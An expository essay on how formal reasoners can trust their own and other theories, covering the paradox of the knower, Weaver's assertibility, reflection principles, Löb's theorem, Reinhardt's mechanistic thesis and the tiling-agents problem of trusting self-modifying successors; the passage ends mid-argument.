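- Whatever the agent knows is true.
- The agent knows each instance of the previous principle.
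- The agent knows every theorem of a small fragment of arithmetic.
- If the agent knows "if A, then B" and knows A, it knows B.

The contradiction is the paradox of the knower, which also arises in Ahrenbach's logics. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence β equivalent to "the agent does not know β", and the first assumption lets us prove β. The other three assumptions guarantee that the agent can prove β the same way, so it knows β, which contradicts β.

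The same problem arises for belief, even though beliefs can be false. Self-reference made KD45, a logic of belief, inconsistent, and Bolander proves a similar result for a belief predicate. Suppose that the agent believes the same fragment of arithmetic, believes the consequences of its beliefs, never believes both a sentence and its negation, and has positive and negative introspection about its beliefs. Let β be equivalent to "the agent does not believe β". If the agent believed β, it would believe that it does not believe β. By positive introspection, it would also believe that it does, so its beliefs would be contradictory. The agent therefore does not believe β. By negative introspection, it believes that it does not believe β, and so it believes β, which is a contradiction.

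These sentences are contrived, but an agent can run into the same trouble in ordinary work. Bolander describes a robot that moves blocks, which a user asks to move a striped block it has never encountered. The robot should notice that it knows nothing about this block, and it might record this as "I know no sentence that mentions the striped block". But this sentence mentions the striped block, so it would be false if the robot knew it. Since only true sentences can be known, the robot cannot know it.

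Going back to modal operators helps only as long as the language remains weak. Perlis adds an operator Sub(P, Q, R), which asserts the result of replacing every R in P except the last with Q. Let N be the formula "not Sub(P, P, P)". Then Sub(N, N, P) asserts the result of replacing every P in N except the last with N, which is "not Sub(N, N, P)". Sub(N, N, P) is therefore equivalent to its own negation. Perlis considers this kind of substitution essential for everyday reasoning about language, as in "if you had said John instead of Mr. Smith, I would have understood".

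### Limiting what the principles cover

Bolander keeps the self-referential sentences in the language but doesn't apply the principles of knowledge to them. He builds on a theorem by Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque, who restricted the principles to sentences in which K is attached only to particular sentences, never to a variable. With this restriction, Montague's four assumptions are consistent. But an ordinary modal logic can express all the sentences that meet it, so the agent gains little from having a predicate.

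Bolander then draws a graph whose points are the sentences of the language. An arrow leads from "the agent knows A" to A, from a compound sentence to its parts, and from a general sentence to its instances. A sentence refers to itself, directly or indirectly, if following the arrows can lead back to it. He uses this graph to prove that the principles remain consistent for a larger class of sentences, which he calls grounded. A grounded sentence can't apply K to a variable directly, but it can mention a sentence that does.

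For example, "the robot knows that it knows nothing about the striped block" is grounded, but "the robot knows nothing about the striped block" is not, so the theorem does not guarantee that the robot can safely infer the second from the first. It also doesn't cover "I have no contradictory knowledge", nor would it cover "everything I know is true", because both generalise over what the agent knows. Bolander then refines the graph by removing arrows that can't affect whether a sentence is true. This is meant to allow generalisations restricted to sentences that don't mention knowledge, such as "I know no basic fact about the striped block's position". These would be enough for the robot, but an agent that wants to trust its own reasoning about knowledge also needs to generalise over sentences that mention knowledge.

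Perlis mostly changes the principles instead. In one of his theories, an agent believes what it can prove, and knowledge is true belief, so "Whatever I know is true" holds almost by definition. However, the agent has no general reason to think that its beliefs count as knowledge, so it still lacks a general way to get from "proved" to "true".

Another of Perlis's theories comes closer to self-confidence. It starts with a theory S that does not contain a belief predicate, and adds "if I believe A, then A" for every sentence A of S. An agent may hold "if I believe I have an elder brother, then I have one" without having any belief about whether it has one. He proves that the resulting theory is consistent by interpreting "believe" as "true in a given model of S". The proof depends on A not containing the belief predicate, so the agent cannot extend this trust to its beliefs about its own beliefs.

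Perlis illustrates the difficulty using an agent that has exactly two beliefs. If it comes to believe "I have exactly two beliefs", it now has three, and the new one is false. "I have at least two beliefs" would have stayed true. A claim about everything an agent believes can likewise stop being true when the agent accepts it.

### Assertibility

Weaver replaces truth with a weaker notion. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. In mathematics, such a justification is a conclusive argument, which need not be a derivation in any particular formal system. One could object that this is too vague to analyse, and Weaver's best reply is to give axioms for it. If As(A) means that A is assertible, the axioms are:

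1. As(A or B) ↔ As(A) or As(B)
2. As(A and B) ↔ As(A) and As(B)
3. If As(A(n̄)) for some n, then As(there is an n such that A(n))
4. As(for every n, A(n)) ↔ for every n, As(A(n̄))
5. As(if A, then B) → (As(A) → As(B))
6. A → As(A)

Weaver calls the last axiom capture. He uses intuitionistic logic, in which asserting A requires a proof of A. Anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one, and so can show that A is assertible. Capture therefore doesn't mean that every truth has a proof. Weaver also doesn't assume that "As(A) or not As(A)" always holds.

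The system has no axiom As(A) → A, which Weaver calls release. Weaver thinks adopting release would be circular, because it would mean affirming that all proofs are valid, including those that use release.

The liar sentence shows why omitting release matters. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is assertible. So L is false, and by capture "not L" is assertible. In intuitionistic logic, the argument stops here unless we add release, which would let us infer L from "L is assertible". Since L is false, it would follow that L is not assertible. But that is equivalent to L, so we would have a contradiction.

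### A system that proves its theorems assertible

Let W be the system obtained by adding these axioms, and induction for the enlarged language, to a theory S that extends PA. Capture shows that any given axiom of W is assertible, but this again gives only a list of separate statements, one for each axiom. Weaver therefore adds one more sentence, the jump axiom, which states that all the other axioms are assertible. Since it is a single sentence, capture is enough to show that it is assertible too.

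W can now prove

∀x ( Prov_W(x) → As(x) ).

The proof resembles CT's proof that PA is sound. The axioms are assertible and the rule of inference preserves assertibility, so by induction every theorem is assertible. But here the theorems are W's own, including those that mention assertibility.

W also proves that its own consistency is assertible. It proves that for every n, W proves "n does not code a proof of 0=1 in W". Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and by axiom 4 so is the general sentence, which is Con(W). This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because without release, W can't infer Con(W) from As(Con(W)).

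The result would be worthless if W could also prove that false sentences are assertible. Weaver shows that if S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, W does not prove A, As(A), As(As(A)), or any further repetition. His proof marks sentences as false in stages. The first stage marks every false sentence of arithmetic, but no sentence of the form As(A). At each later stage, As(A) is marked if A was marked at the stage before. Weaver checks that no axiom of W is ever marked and that the rule of inference never leads from unmarked sentences to a marked one, so no theorem of W is ever marked false.

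It would not be enough for S to be consistent. The theory U is PA plus the denial of Con(PA), and it is consistent. But if S is U, then W proves that 0=1 is provable, and therefore assertible. W is still consistent, because interpreting "assertible" as applying to every sentence violates none of the axioms.

### Is assertibility enough for action?

Weaver gives M a new rule, the box rule, by which As(A) permits any action that A permits. M can then act in both of the cases that a broader licence for provable sentences could not handle:

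- If M has proved that for every n, W proves A(n̄), it infers that each A(n̄) is assertible. By axiom 4, "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.
- If M has proved "A₀, or W proves A₀", it infers "A₀ or As(A₀)". By capture, A₀ is assertible in either case.

The rule is also safe for arithmetical licensing sentences if S is sound, because W then never proves that a false one is assertible. But M can't establish this by reasoning in W. It can't even prove that 0=1 is not assertible. W proves that if 0=1 is provable in W, then it is assertible, so if W also proved that 0=1 is not assertible, it would prove Con(W). M therefore can't rule out that every sentence is assertible, in which case the box rule would permit everything. This would happen if M's designer had mistakenly started from U.

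So assertibility is enough for a machine whose designer has good reason to think that S is sound and has written the box rule into its licence. Axiom 5 lets M conclude that the consequences of an assertible sentence are also assertible, so it can keep reasoning from them. Assertibility is not enough for an agent that must prove that an action will achieve its goal. Such an agent may prove that "this action will achieve the goal" is assertible, but without release it can't conclude that the action will achieve the goal.

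The theorem about W is a single sentence about all of W's theorems, but Prov_W refers to one fixed list of axioms. If M learns something and adds it as an axiom, M then reasons in a larger theory, while the old sentence still concerns only W. Perlis raises the same objection to using any standard provability predicate for an agent's beliefs. The predicate's definition fixes which steps count as a proof, so after the agent learns something, the predicate describes how the agent used to reason.

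## Why must self-confidence speak of theories in general?

The predicate Prov_W has the axioms of W built into it, just as "x is greater than 7" has the number 7 built into it. To make a claim that still applies after the agent's axioms change, we have to replace the fixed theory with a variable, as in "x is greater than y". The variables of arithmetic range over numbers, so we need a number for each theory.

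### Turning a theory into a number

Logicians usually specify a theory by a formula that defines its set of axioms, as in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019). A program that lists the axioms one by one also specifies the theory. Programs are strings of symbols, so they can be coded as numbers, and the code of a program that lists the axioms of T is an index of T. Suppose that 17 codes a program that lists PA's axioms, and 23 codes a program that lists the same axioms together with Con(PA).

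Checking a proof is still mechanical when the theory is one of the inputs. Let Prf(e, y, x) mean that y codes a proof of the sentence with code x from axioms that program e lists. Next to each axiom, the proof gives the number of steps e takes to list it. To check the axiom, a computer runs e for that many steps and looks at the output. Without the number of steps, it might wait forever for an axiom that e never lists. We can now define

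Prov(e, x): there is a number y such that Prf(e, y, x).

Prov(17, x) then does the work of Prov_PA(x), and because e is an ordinary number variable, we can put a quantifier in front of it:

∀e ( Adm(e) → ∀x ( Prov(e, x) → True(x) ) )

The general trust claim is that, for every theory e that meets the admission condition Adm(e), whatever e proves is true. The admission condition is the test a theory must pass before the agent trusts it.

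The claim still needs a truth predicate. With a partial truth predicate, the whole claim is a sentence of arithmetic, but it covers only what e proves up to a fixed level of complexity. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) calls a theory Γ-sound if every sentence in the class Γ that it proves is true. An agent that wants to know whether programs halt needs soundness only for a small Γ.

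Whether the claim is true and useful depends on the admission condition. If every theory meets it, the claim is false, because some programs list 0=1 as an axiom. If the condition is "e is sound", the claim is true but useless. A useful condition is one the agent can establish without first establishing soundness. "Every axiom e lists is an axiom of PA" is an example, since CT, the theory of truth for arithmetic, proves that all such theories are sound.

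### The agent's axioms change as it learns

Suppose M reasons in S and accepts global reflection for S. At noon M reads a gauge and adds the axiom R, "the pressure at noon was 40". M's assistant, which has the same reading, reports a proof of the licensing sentence A₀ from S and R. Global reflection for S does not cover this proof, because R is not an axiom of S.

In this case M can repair the gap. M can turn any proof of A₀ from S and R into a proof in S of "if R, then A₀". S is sound, so this conditional is true. M also accepts R, so it can conclude A₀.

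But suppose M wants to decide this evening whether to keep the assistant running tomorrow. It doesn't know tomorrow's reading, so it has to reason that for any true sentence r, S plus r proves only true sentences. Each r gives a different theory, so by quantifying over sentences, M is in effect quantifying over theories.

M can prove this generalisation from global reflection for S, by the same argument it used for R. It can't prove it from the local reflection list, which covers each r separately. So learning does require a general claim, but a truth predicate for M's existing language is enough for this one. That predicate is no longer enough if M acquires a thermometer and a new symbol for temperature, because it doesn't apply to sentences that contain the new symbol.

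### Trusting a theory creates another theory

*The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019) observes that anyone who commits to the axioms of T should, it seems, also commit to reflection for T. An agent that does so moves from T to T⁺, which is T plus local reflection for T, but the new axioms don't cover proofs in T⁺.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) ran into this problem while building reflection into software for HOL, a higher-order logic used in proof assistants. In their system, an outer copy of HOL can rely on the proofs of an inner copy because the outer copy has an extra assumption, that a very large infinite set exists. The inner copy can't use this assumption again to justify relying on a third copy. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore extended the reflection principle with a device called model polymorphism, so that a self-modifying system can reason this way more than once.

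A variable over theories removes the need to start again for each new theory. Let r(e) be an index of the theory that results from adding local reflection for e to e. A simple program can compute r(e) from e. We can then prove:

For every e, if e is sound, then r(e) is sound.

The proof that if T is sound, then T⁺ is sound works the same way for every e, and CT can carry it out for theories in the language of arithmetic. Since CT also proves that PA is sound, it follows that r(17), r(r(17)) and r(r(r(17))) are sound. By induction, CT proves a single sentence stating that every theory in this series is sound. An agent that could only make claims about named theories would need infinitely many claims to cover the same series.

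### The agent must judge reasoners it has not yet built or met

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) compares a military drone with an AI general that has to run a whole war. Ordinary program verification might establish that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general is harder to verify because it is supposed to come up with plans that its designers didn't think of.

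A designer can't approve such a system by working out everything it would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If an agent could predict in advance what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be any smarter. A slow agent could predict a faster one given enough time, but an agent that did all its successor's work beforehand would have little reason to build it.

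People rely on systems without predicting exactly what they will do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers ran it against Garry Kasparov without knowing which moves it would make. They could believe it was trying to win because they knew how it searched through possible continuations. Similarly, a chess player who decides to think for another minute relies on their own future thinking without yet knowing what they will conclude.

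Arbital states the formal version as a rule that an agent should discuss its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. For example, suppose M is about to build a successor that acts only when it has proved an action safe. M can't go through a list such as "it will open the valve at 9:04, which is safe". It has to reason about all actions at once:

1. For every action b, if the successor takes b, then theory e proves that b is safe.
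2. For every action b, if e proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is safe.

M can get the first line from the successor's source code. The second line is a soundness claim about e, restricted to sentences about safety. If M knows which theory the successor will use, and the successor will never change it, then e can be a name for that theory, and M needs variables only for actions and sentences. If the successor might adopt other theories or build successors of its own, M needs the second line for every theory that any of them might use.

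Commenters on the LessWrong post *AI reflection problem* explain why the quantifier matters. For any particular number y and sentence A, a theory T proves "if y codes a T-proof of A, then A", because T can check y. If y codes a proof of A, T proves A, and otherwise T proves that y doesn't code one. But an agent that wants to hand its work to a successor using T needs this for every y at once, including proofs nobody has found. "For every y, if y codes a proof of A, then A" is equivalent to "if T proves A, then A". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for sentences A that it already proves.

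*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a toy problem that defines success by quantifying over successors. A program is asked either whether it would like chocolate or whether it accepts a given program as its successor. It wins if it says yes to chocolate, every program it accepts says yes too, every program those programs accept does the same, and so on. Checking one named successor isn't enough to show that a program wins, because winning depends on every program it would accept.

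### A policy does not name a theory

An agent might follow the policy "trust whatever theory I come to accept". It can't replace "whatever theory I come to accept" with the name of a theory, because which one it accepts will depend on future evidence and arguments. It could judge each theory later, but it may have to choose a policy now.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can accept new axioms whenever one colleague recommends them, or only after three independent groups have searched for contradictions and found none. The second policy costs more. To decide whether it is worth the cost, the agent has to compare two claims:

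- Every theory that the colleague recommends is sound.
- Every theory that survives the three searches is sound.

Each is a general trust claim with a different admission condition. The agent can evaluate them before any theory has passed either test.

Software that rewrites itself raises the same issue. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that such a system require its modifications to carry proofs, so that one can prove properties of the system even though it can change. The requirement has to cover modifications that nobody has written yet, so it can't refer to them by name.

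### PA and its finite parts

A reasoner can prove a claim about each theory separately without being able to prove it about all of them, even when the separate claims follow a pattern. For example, PA proves that each finite subset of its axioms is consistent, but it doesn't prove the general statement that all of them are.

*Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) calls a theory reflexive if it proves the consistency of each of its finite parts, and credits Andrzej Mostowski with a result that includes the reflexivity of PA. For a fixed k, PA can argue as follows:

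1. The first k axioms have limited complexity, so there is a partial truth predicate that covers them. PA proves each of these axioms, and so proves that each is true in this sense.
2. Suppose there were a proof of 0=1 from these axioms. By a standard theorem of logic, cut elimination, we can rewrite the proof so that no line is more complex than the predicate can handle.
3. The rules of logic lead from true sentences only to true sentences, so by induction every line of the proof is true.
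4. But 0=1 is not true, so there is no such proof.

As k increases, the axioms become more complex, and the argument needs higher-level truth predicates. PA has no single truth predicate that works for every k, so it can't combine the arguments into one. The same pattern appears in the theories IΣ_n, which restrict PA's induction axioms to formulas of level n. Each IΣ_{n+1} proves that IΣ_n is consistent, but none proves its own consistency.

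Let f(k) be an index of the theory whose axioms are the first k axioms of PA, and let Con(e) be the statement that e does not prove 0=1. PA proves Con(f(0)), Con(f(1)), Con(f(2)) and so on. The general statement is

∀k Con(f(k)).

The general statement implies Con(PA), as we have seen. Con(PA) also implies the general statement, because PA contains all the axioms of every f(k). PA can prove that the two are equivalent, so if PA is consistent, it can't prove the general statement.

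It also follows that no finite set of axioms is enough for PA, as *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm* (2018) points out. If one were, PA would prove that set consistent and thereby prove its own consistency.

A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. Models help to explain how every instance of a general statement can hold while the statement itself fails. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) describes the usual way to construct a nonstandard model of PA, which is to add a new symbol c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. For any finite set of these axioms, some ordinary number is large enough to satisfy them all. By the compactness theorem, some model of PA therefore satisfies all the new axioms together, and in that model c is greater than every ordinary number.

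The theory U, which is PA plus the denial of Con(PA), also has models. In each of them, no ordinary number codes a proof of 0=1, but some number larger than all the ordinary ones does. PA has no axiom that excludes such numbers.

### Does the list of instances already express consistency?

Artemov (2025) argues in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* that the consistency of PA is the series of sentences "n does not code a derivation of 0=1", for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The single sentence Con(PA) is stronger than this series, so he concludes that PA's inability to prove Con(PA) doesn't show that PA can't prove its own consistency.

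*Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) explains how PA proves the series. A program called a selector takes a derivation D, finds a number k such that D uses only the first k axioms, and uses PA's proof that these axioms are consistent to produce a PA-proof that D does not end in 0=1. PA also proves that the selector works for every D. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, notes that a theory with a selector proof of a series proves every sentence in that series.

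Even if this account of consistency is right, it doesn't give an agent what it needs. PA proves that for every n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0=1. Weaver's machine is in the same position when it knows it can prove each instance but can't conclude the general sentence.

A selector for this series is also too easy to find. Weaver's argument for that case supplies one for any theory that contains PA, even U, which proves its own inconsistency. Artemov's selector goes through the finite parts, which this one does not, but an agent still can't treat the mere existence of a verified selector as evidence that a theory is trustworthy.

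Reflexivity has the same weakness. *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (2016) notes that a reflexive theory need not have any reflection principles. The paper adds that for weak theories it matters how one defines the parts, for example as the first n axioms or as the axioms whose codes are at most n.

### What every consistent theory gets right

There is a general trust claim that PA does prove, and its admission condition is much weaker than soundness. Let B be a weak theory of arithmetic that can confirm the result of any finite calculation. Robinson arithmetic, which has a few axioms for addition and multiplication and no induction, is enough. Then:

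For every e, if e is consistent and extends B, every Π1 sentence that e proves is true.

The proof generalises the reason an agent that accepts Con(T) can rely on T's Π1 theorems. Suppose e extends B and proves that every number passes a mechanical check C, but some number n fails. B proves by calculation that n fails, so e proves this too. But e also proves that n passes, so e is inconsistent.

This argument does not depend on what else e contains. PA can carry it out with e as a variable because PA proves, as a single general statement, that B confirms the result of every finite calculation, and because PA can define truth for Π1 sentences.

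An agent can therefore rely on part of what another reasoner proves without sharing or even believing that reasoner's axioms. For example, it can use U's proofs that programs never halt, but not U's proofs that programs do halt. Many safety requirements for software are Π1 sentences, such as "at every step, the controller keeps the valve closed".

The theorem can also settle conflicts between theories. Suppose two consistent theories extend B, and one proves that program p never halts while the other proves that p halts. Then p never halts, even if the first theory's other axioms are very strange.

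*Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) contains a mathematical example. Slow consistency is a weaker relative of Con(PA), and iterating it gives an infinite series of Π1 statements. The paper shows that if PA is consistent, so is a certain extension of PA that proves these statements. A consistent extension of PA proves only true Π1 sentences, so the statements are true, and the argument doesn't need to show that the extension is sound.

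The agent still needs grounds for believing that the other theory is consistent. Consistency is itself a Π1 property, so a search can refute it but never confirm it. Sometimes the agent can derive it from something it already accepts. For example, PA proves that if PA is consistent, then U is too, so an agent that accepts Con(PA) can admit U.

### Why a theory cannot admit itself

The general trust claim covers many theories, and it would be natural for an agent to include its own. Suppose that a theory T contains PA, t is an index of T, and T proves both of the following:

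- Every theory that meets the admission condition is sound.
- t meets the admission condition.

We can put t in place of e, so T proves that whatever t proves is true. T also proves that 0=1 is not true, so it proves Con(T), and by Gödel's second theorem T is inconsistent.

The proof uses only one consequence of soundness, that a sound theory doesn't prove 0=1. Any kind of trust with this consequence leads to the same result, so restricting the claim to Π1 sentences doesn't help. The result also doesn't require T to prove that t is its own index.

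T may meet its own condition even if it can't prove that it does. For example, PA proves that every consistent theory extending B is right about Π1 sentences, and PA is presumably such a theory. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't apply this theorem to itself. In general, if T is consistent and proves that everything meeting the condition is sound, then T can't prove that it meets the condition.

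Soares and Fallenstein would like an agent to be able to notice that a smarter successor "uses reasoning similar to mine" and conclude that the successor's reasoning is sound because its own is. The agent would then admit any theory similar to its own. Every theory is similar to itself, so if the agent can prove this about its own theory, it has admitted that theory. Soares and Fallenstein accordingly list how to trust similar reasoners without paradox as an open problem.

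Trusting a stronger theory is no better for T. Suppose T proves that e is consistent, and e includes T. Then e also proves that e is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem e is inconsistent. A finite calculation can exhibit the contradiction in e, so T also proves that e is inconsistent, and T is therefore inconsistent.

Two agents can't get around this by vouching for each other. Suppose T₁ proves that T₂ is sound, and T₂ proves that T₁ is sound. Then T₂ proves Con(T₁). This proof can be checked in T₁, so T₁ proves that T₂ proves Con(T₁). Since T₁ also proves that T₂ is sound, it proves Con(T₁) and is therefore inconsistent. By the same argument, T₂ is inconsistent. Since Con(T₁) is a Π1 sentence, the argument still works if each theory proves only that the other is consistent.

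### When an agent can do without the variable

An agent needs a variable over theories if it has to state, in advance and in one sentence, that it trusts theories it can't list. Many agents don't have to do this.

A commenter on *AI reflection problem* describes an agent made of two programs. O acts in the world. M searches for proofs that some other program would do better, and replaces O when it finds one. M never modifies itself, so its theory stays the same. The commenter expects M to find many easy improvements to O without running into Löb's theorem, and this seems right for programs that just act more efficiently. If the new O would itself act on proofs, M has to trust O's theory, but it can do so with a claim about that one named theory, provided the theory is weaker than M's own. M would no longer be a fixed reasoner if O could modify it, and another commenter asks whether M would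 have to consider that possibility.

A fixed list of theories is just as easy to handle. If a laboratory uses one prover for PA and another for IΣ₂, its designers can add one reflection principle for each. A system that requires proofs of its future modifications, as Amin proposes, needs a policy that generalises over modifications, but the policy doesn't have to generalise over theories if a fixed checker verifies all the proofs in one named theory.

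A single theory can sometimes stand in for infinitely many. Suppose a program can list all the theories that meet the admission condition, and let V be the theory that contains all their axioms. If every admitted theory is sound, all of V's axioms are true, so V is sound. Conversely, if V is sound, so is every theory whose axioms it contains. "Every admitted theory is sound" is therefore equivalent to "V is sound". The generalisation over theories is now in the program that lists V's axioms.

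This substitution fails when the admitted theories contradict each other. PA plus Con(PA) and PA plus the negation of Con(PA) are both consistent, so the theorem about Π1 sentences applies to each of them, but their combined axioms are inconsistent. One can restate the theorem with a variable over sentences ("every Π1 sentence that is consistent with B is true"), but not as a claim about one combined theory.

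M's gauge causes the same problem. If M combined all the theories it might accept tomorrow, the result would contain both "the pressure at noon was 40" and "the pressure at noon was 50". M will accept at most one of these statements, and tonight it doesn't know which.

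## Can a reasoner know which theory it is?

One theory has many indices, because many programs list the same axioms. Suppose program 17 lists PA's axioms. Program 31 does the same, but before listing each axiom it tests the next even number against Goldbach's conjecture, and it stops if the number fails. If the conjecture is true, both programs list the same axioms. An agent that hasn't settled the conjecture can't conclude this, so what it can prove about its own theory may depend on how it describes that theory.

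### Feferman's description of arithmetic

In 1960 the logician Solomon Feferman gave an extreme example. He described PA's axioms in such a way that PA can prove the described theory consistent. Put the axioms of PA in a fixed order, and let F be the theory with this description:

The nth axiom of PA is an axiom of F if and only if the first n axioms of PA are consistent.

Since PA is consistent, every axiom passes the test, and F is simply PA. The following argument, which PA can carry out, shows that F is consistent:

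1. Suppose there is a proof of 0=1 from F's axioms. It uses finitely many of them. Let the mth axiom of PA be the last one it uses.
2. The mth axiom belongs to F, so the first m axioms of PA are consistent.
3. But the proof uses only axioms from among the first m, so those axioms are inconsistent, which is a contradiction.

The argument gives no real assurance because it doesn't depend on what the axioms are. It also works for the unsound theory U, and even for a theory whose hundredth axiom is 0=1. F then leaves out 0=1 and every axiom after it, so F is consistent but is no longer the theory we wanted to know about.

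To learn something about PA, an agent would also have to prove that F contains all of PA's axioms. That amounts to proving that every finite part of PA is consistent. PA can prove this for each part separately, but it can't prove the general statement.

Feferman's description is not an index, because a program that followed it would have to confirm that the first n axioms are consistent before listing the nth, and no finite search can confirm that. If a program e lists PA's axioms, then PA can't prove Con(e), even if PA can't prove that e lists them, because the three conditions behind Löb's theorem still hold for Prov(e, x). So an agent can't prove its own consistency by choosing a clever index.

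### How a program can refer to its own code

It may seem impossible for a theory to contain its own index. The index codes a program that lists the axioms, and one of those axioms would have to mention the index. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that this is possible. Let f be any computable function that turns programs into programs. Then there is a program n that does the same thing as the program f(n). The proof has three steps:

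1. For each number x, let d(x) be the program "run program x on input x, treat the result as the code of a program, and run that program". A computer can write down d(x) without running it.
2. Let v be a program that computes f(d(x)) from x.
3. Let n be d(v). When n runs, it runs v on input v. The result is f(d(v)), which is f(n), and n then runs f(n).

The diagonal lemma uses the same trick. A programmer can write a program as if its first line were "let n be my own code".

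### "I know that some program..." and "there is a program that I know..."

The results about machines that know things grew out of a dispute over the human mind. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's theorems show that minds are not machines, because for any formal system a human can see the truth of a sentence the system cannot prove. *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?* (Stern 2018) explains that this requires the human to see that the system is consistent, and that Lucas gave no independent reason to think humans always can. William Reinhardt asked, more precisely, what an idealised reasoner could know about itself if it were a machine.

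He worked with Epistemic Arithmetic, which adds an operator K, for "I know that", to the language of PA. The reasoner knows the axioms of PA and all logical truths. It also knows the consequences of what it knows, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Finally, it is truthful, which means that for every formula φ,

Kφ → φ.

The reasoner also knows that it has each of the listed properties, and this knowledge is its self-confidence. K is an operator, so the language has no automatic way to form a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence", and Montague's paradox does not arise.

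Let W_e be the set of numbers that program e lists, and let φ(x) be a formula such as "program x runs forever". The following three statements differ only in whether, and where, K stands in front.

| Formula | In words | Can a reasoner that knows it is truthful satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| ∃e ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e) | Some program lists exactly the numbers x for which I know φ(x) | Yes |
| K ∃e ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e) | I know that some program lists them | Yes, as Carlson proved |
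| ∃e K ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e) | There is a program that I know lists them | No, as Reinhardt proved |

The last two statements differ in the way that knowing one of the keys on a ring opens a door differs from knowing which key does. The second statement, which Reinhardt called the strong mechanistic thesis, amounts to "I know that I am a machine", and the third amounts to "I am a machine, and I know which one". A reasoner that knows its own code satisfies the third statement for every φ, because it can work out from its code which program lists the numbers in question.

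### Why the reasoner cannot know both

Reinhardt's contradiction needs only one choice of φ(x), and a convenient one is "program x never lists its own code". Suppose the reasoner knows that it is truthful, and also knows that a program e lists exactly the codes of those programs that the reasoner knows never list their own codes. The contradiction comes from asking whether e lists its own code.

1. The reasoner knows that e lists e if and only if it knows that e never lists e.
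2. Suppose that e lists e. By line 1, the reasoner knows that e never lists e.
3. Whatever the reasoner knows is true, so e never lists e, which contradicts the supposition.
4. Therefore, e never lists e.
5. The reasoner knows everything that lines 2 to 4 rely on, so it can repeat the argument. It therefore knows that e never lists e.
6. By line 1, e lists e, which contradicts line 4.

If the reasoner is truthful but doesn't know it, we can still argue from outside as far as line 4, but the reasoner can't get past line 2. Line 5 then fails, and "e never lists e" is true without the reasoner knowing it.

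The proof also fails if the reasoner knows only that some such program exists, because line 5 requires a particular number in place of e. The reasoner can still conclude that the program, whichever it is, never lists its own code, and that the reasoner doesn't know this about that program. This is no more contradictory than knowing that there are truths one doesn't know.

Lines 2 to 4 use only half of line 1, that the reasoner knows whatever e lists. Line 6 uses the other half, which has to be true but which the reasoner doesn't have to know. So a reasoner that knows it is truthful can't even know "whatever this program proves, I know" about the program it actually is.

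### Carlson's proof that it can know it is some program

Reinhardt conjectured that the strong mechanistic thesis is consistent with Epistemic Arithmetic, and Carlson (2000) proved it in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. The proof has to show that all the axioms are true when K is read as "it follows from these axioms that". Most of them are easy to check. For instance, a program can list the axioms, so some program can list everything that follows from them. The difficult one is Kφ → φ, which means under this reading that everything that follows from the axioms is true. To show this, we would like to show first that the axioms are true, but Kφ → φ is one of them.

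Carlson avoided this circle by dividing knowledge into stages. He replaced K with operators K^α, for "I know by stage α". The stages are ordinals, which continue past the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω+1, and much later ε₀. What the reasoner knows by stage α follows from axioms that mention only earlier stages, so we can prove the axioms true stage by stage. Carlson then showed that, among statements that mention only stages below ε₀·n, the reasoner knows the same ones by stage ε₀·n as by stage ε₀·(n+1). We can therefore erase the stage numbers and return to a single K.

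Alexander (2013) gives a simpler proof in *Fast-collapsing theories* that shows more clearly why later stages add nothing. A proof uses finitely many axioms, so it mentions finitely many stages. There is always room for finitely many more stages below a stage such as ω, so we can move any later stages in the proof below it, keeping their order, and the result is still a proof. Alexander needs only the stages below ω·ω. However, his reasoner no longer has the axiom that it knows what it knows, and it keeps all the truthfulness axioms but knows only some instances of the principle that it knows the consequences of its knowledge.

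The same paper calls an axiom generic, roughly, if it remains true however we enlarge the theory that contains it. "Some program lists what I know" remains true as long as a program can list the enlarged set of axioms, whereas "Program n lists exactly what I know" becomes false as soon as the reasoner learns something new. A learning agent therefore has another reason to describe itself with a quantifier.

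Carlson's machine knows "if I know A, then A" for every A, including sentences it doesn't know. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because Löb's proof needs a sentence C equivalent to "if I know C, then A". The diagonal lemma supplies such sentences only for formulas of the language, and the machine can't identify any arithmetical formula as expressing what it knows. The machine knows "I do not know 0=1", and in that sense it knows that it is consistent. But if n is its actual index, it can't prove Con(n).

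We can put this in the form of the general trust claim. Let True_k be the partial truth predicate for level k sentences. The machine knows that

∀e ( ∀x (K True_k(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e) → ∀x (x ∈ W_e → True_k(x)) ).

In words, for every program e, if e lists exactly the level k sentences that I know to be true, then everything e lists is true. The admission condition is, in effect, "e is me". The machine knows that some program meets this condition, but it can't establish that its own index does. This is the same limit on quantified trust, applied to a claim about the reasoner itself.

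### Does the result survive a truth predicate?

Carlson's machine has a list of truthfulness axioms, and Stern shows that the single-sentence version can fail. He treats K as a predicate on codes and writes truthfulness as ∀x (K(x) → True(x)). For True he uses KF, an axiomatic version of Kripke's theory of truth. In KF, if a sentence is true then it holds, and if "A or B" is true then A is true or B is true. Stern then assumes that the reasoner is some theory σ, without assuming that it knows which, and derives a contradiction:

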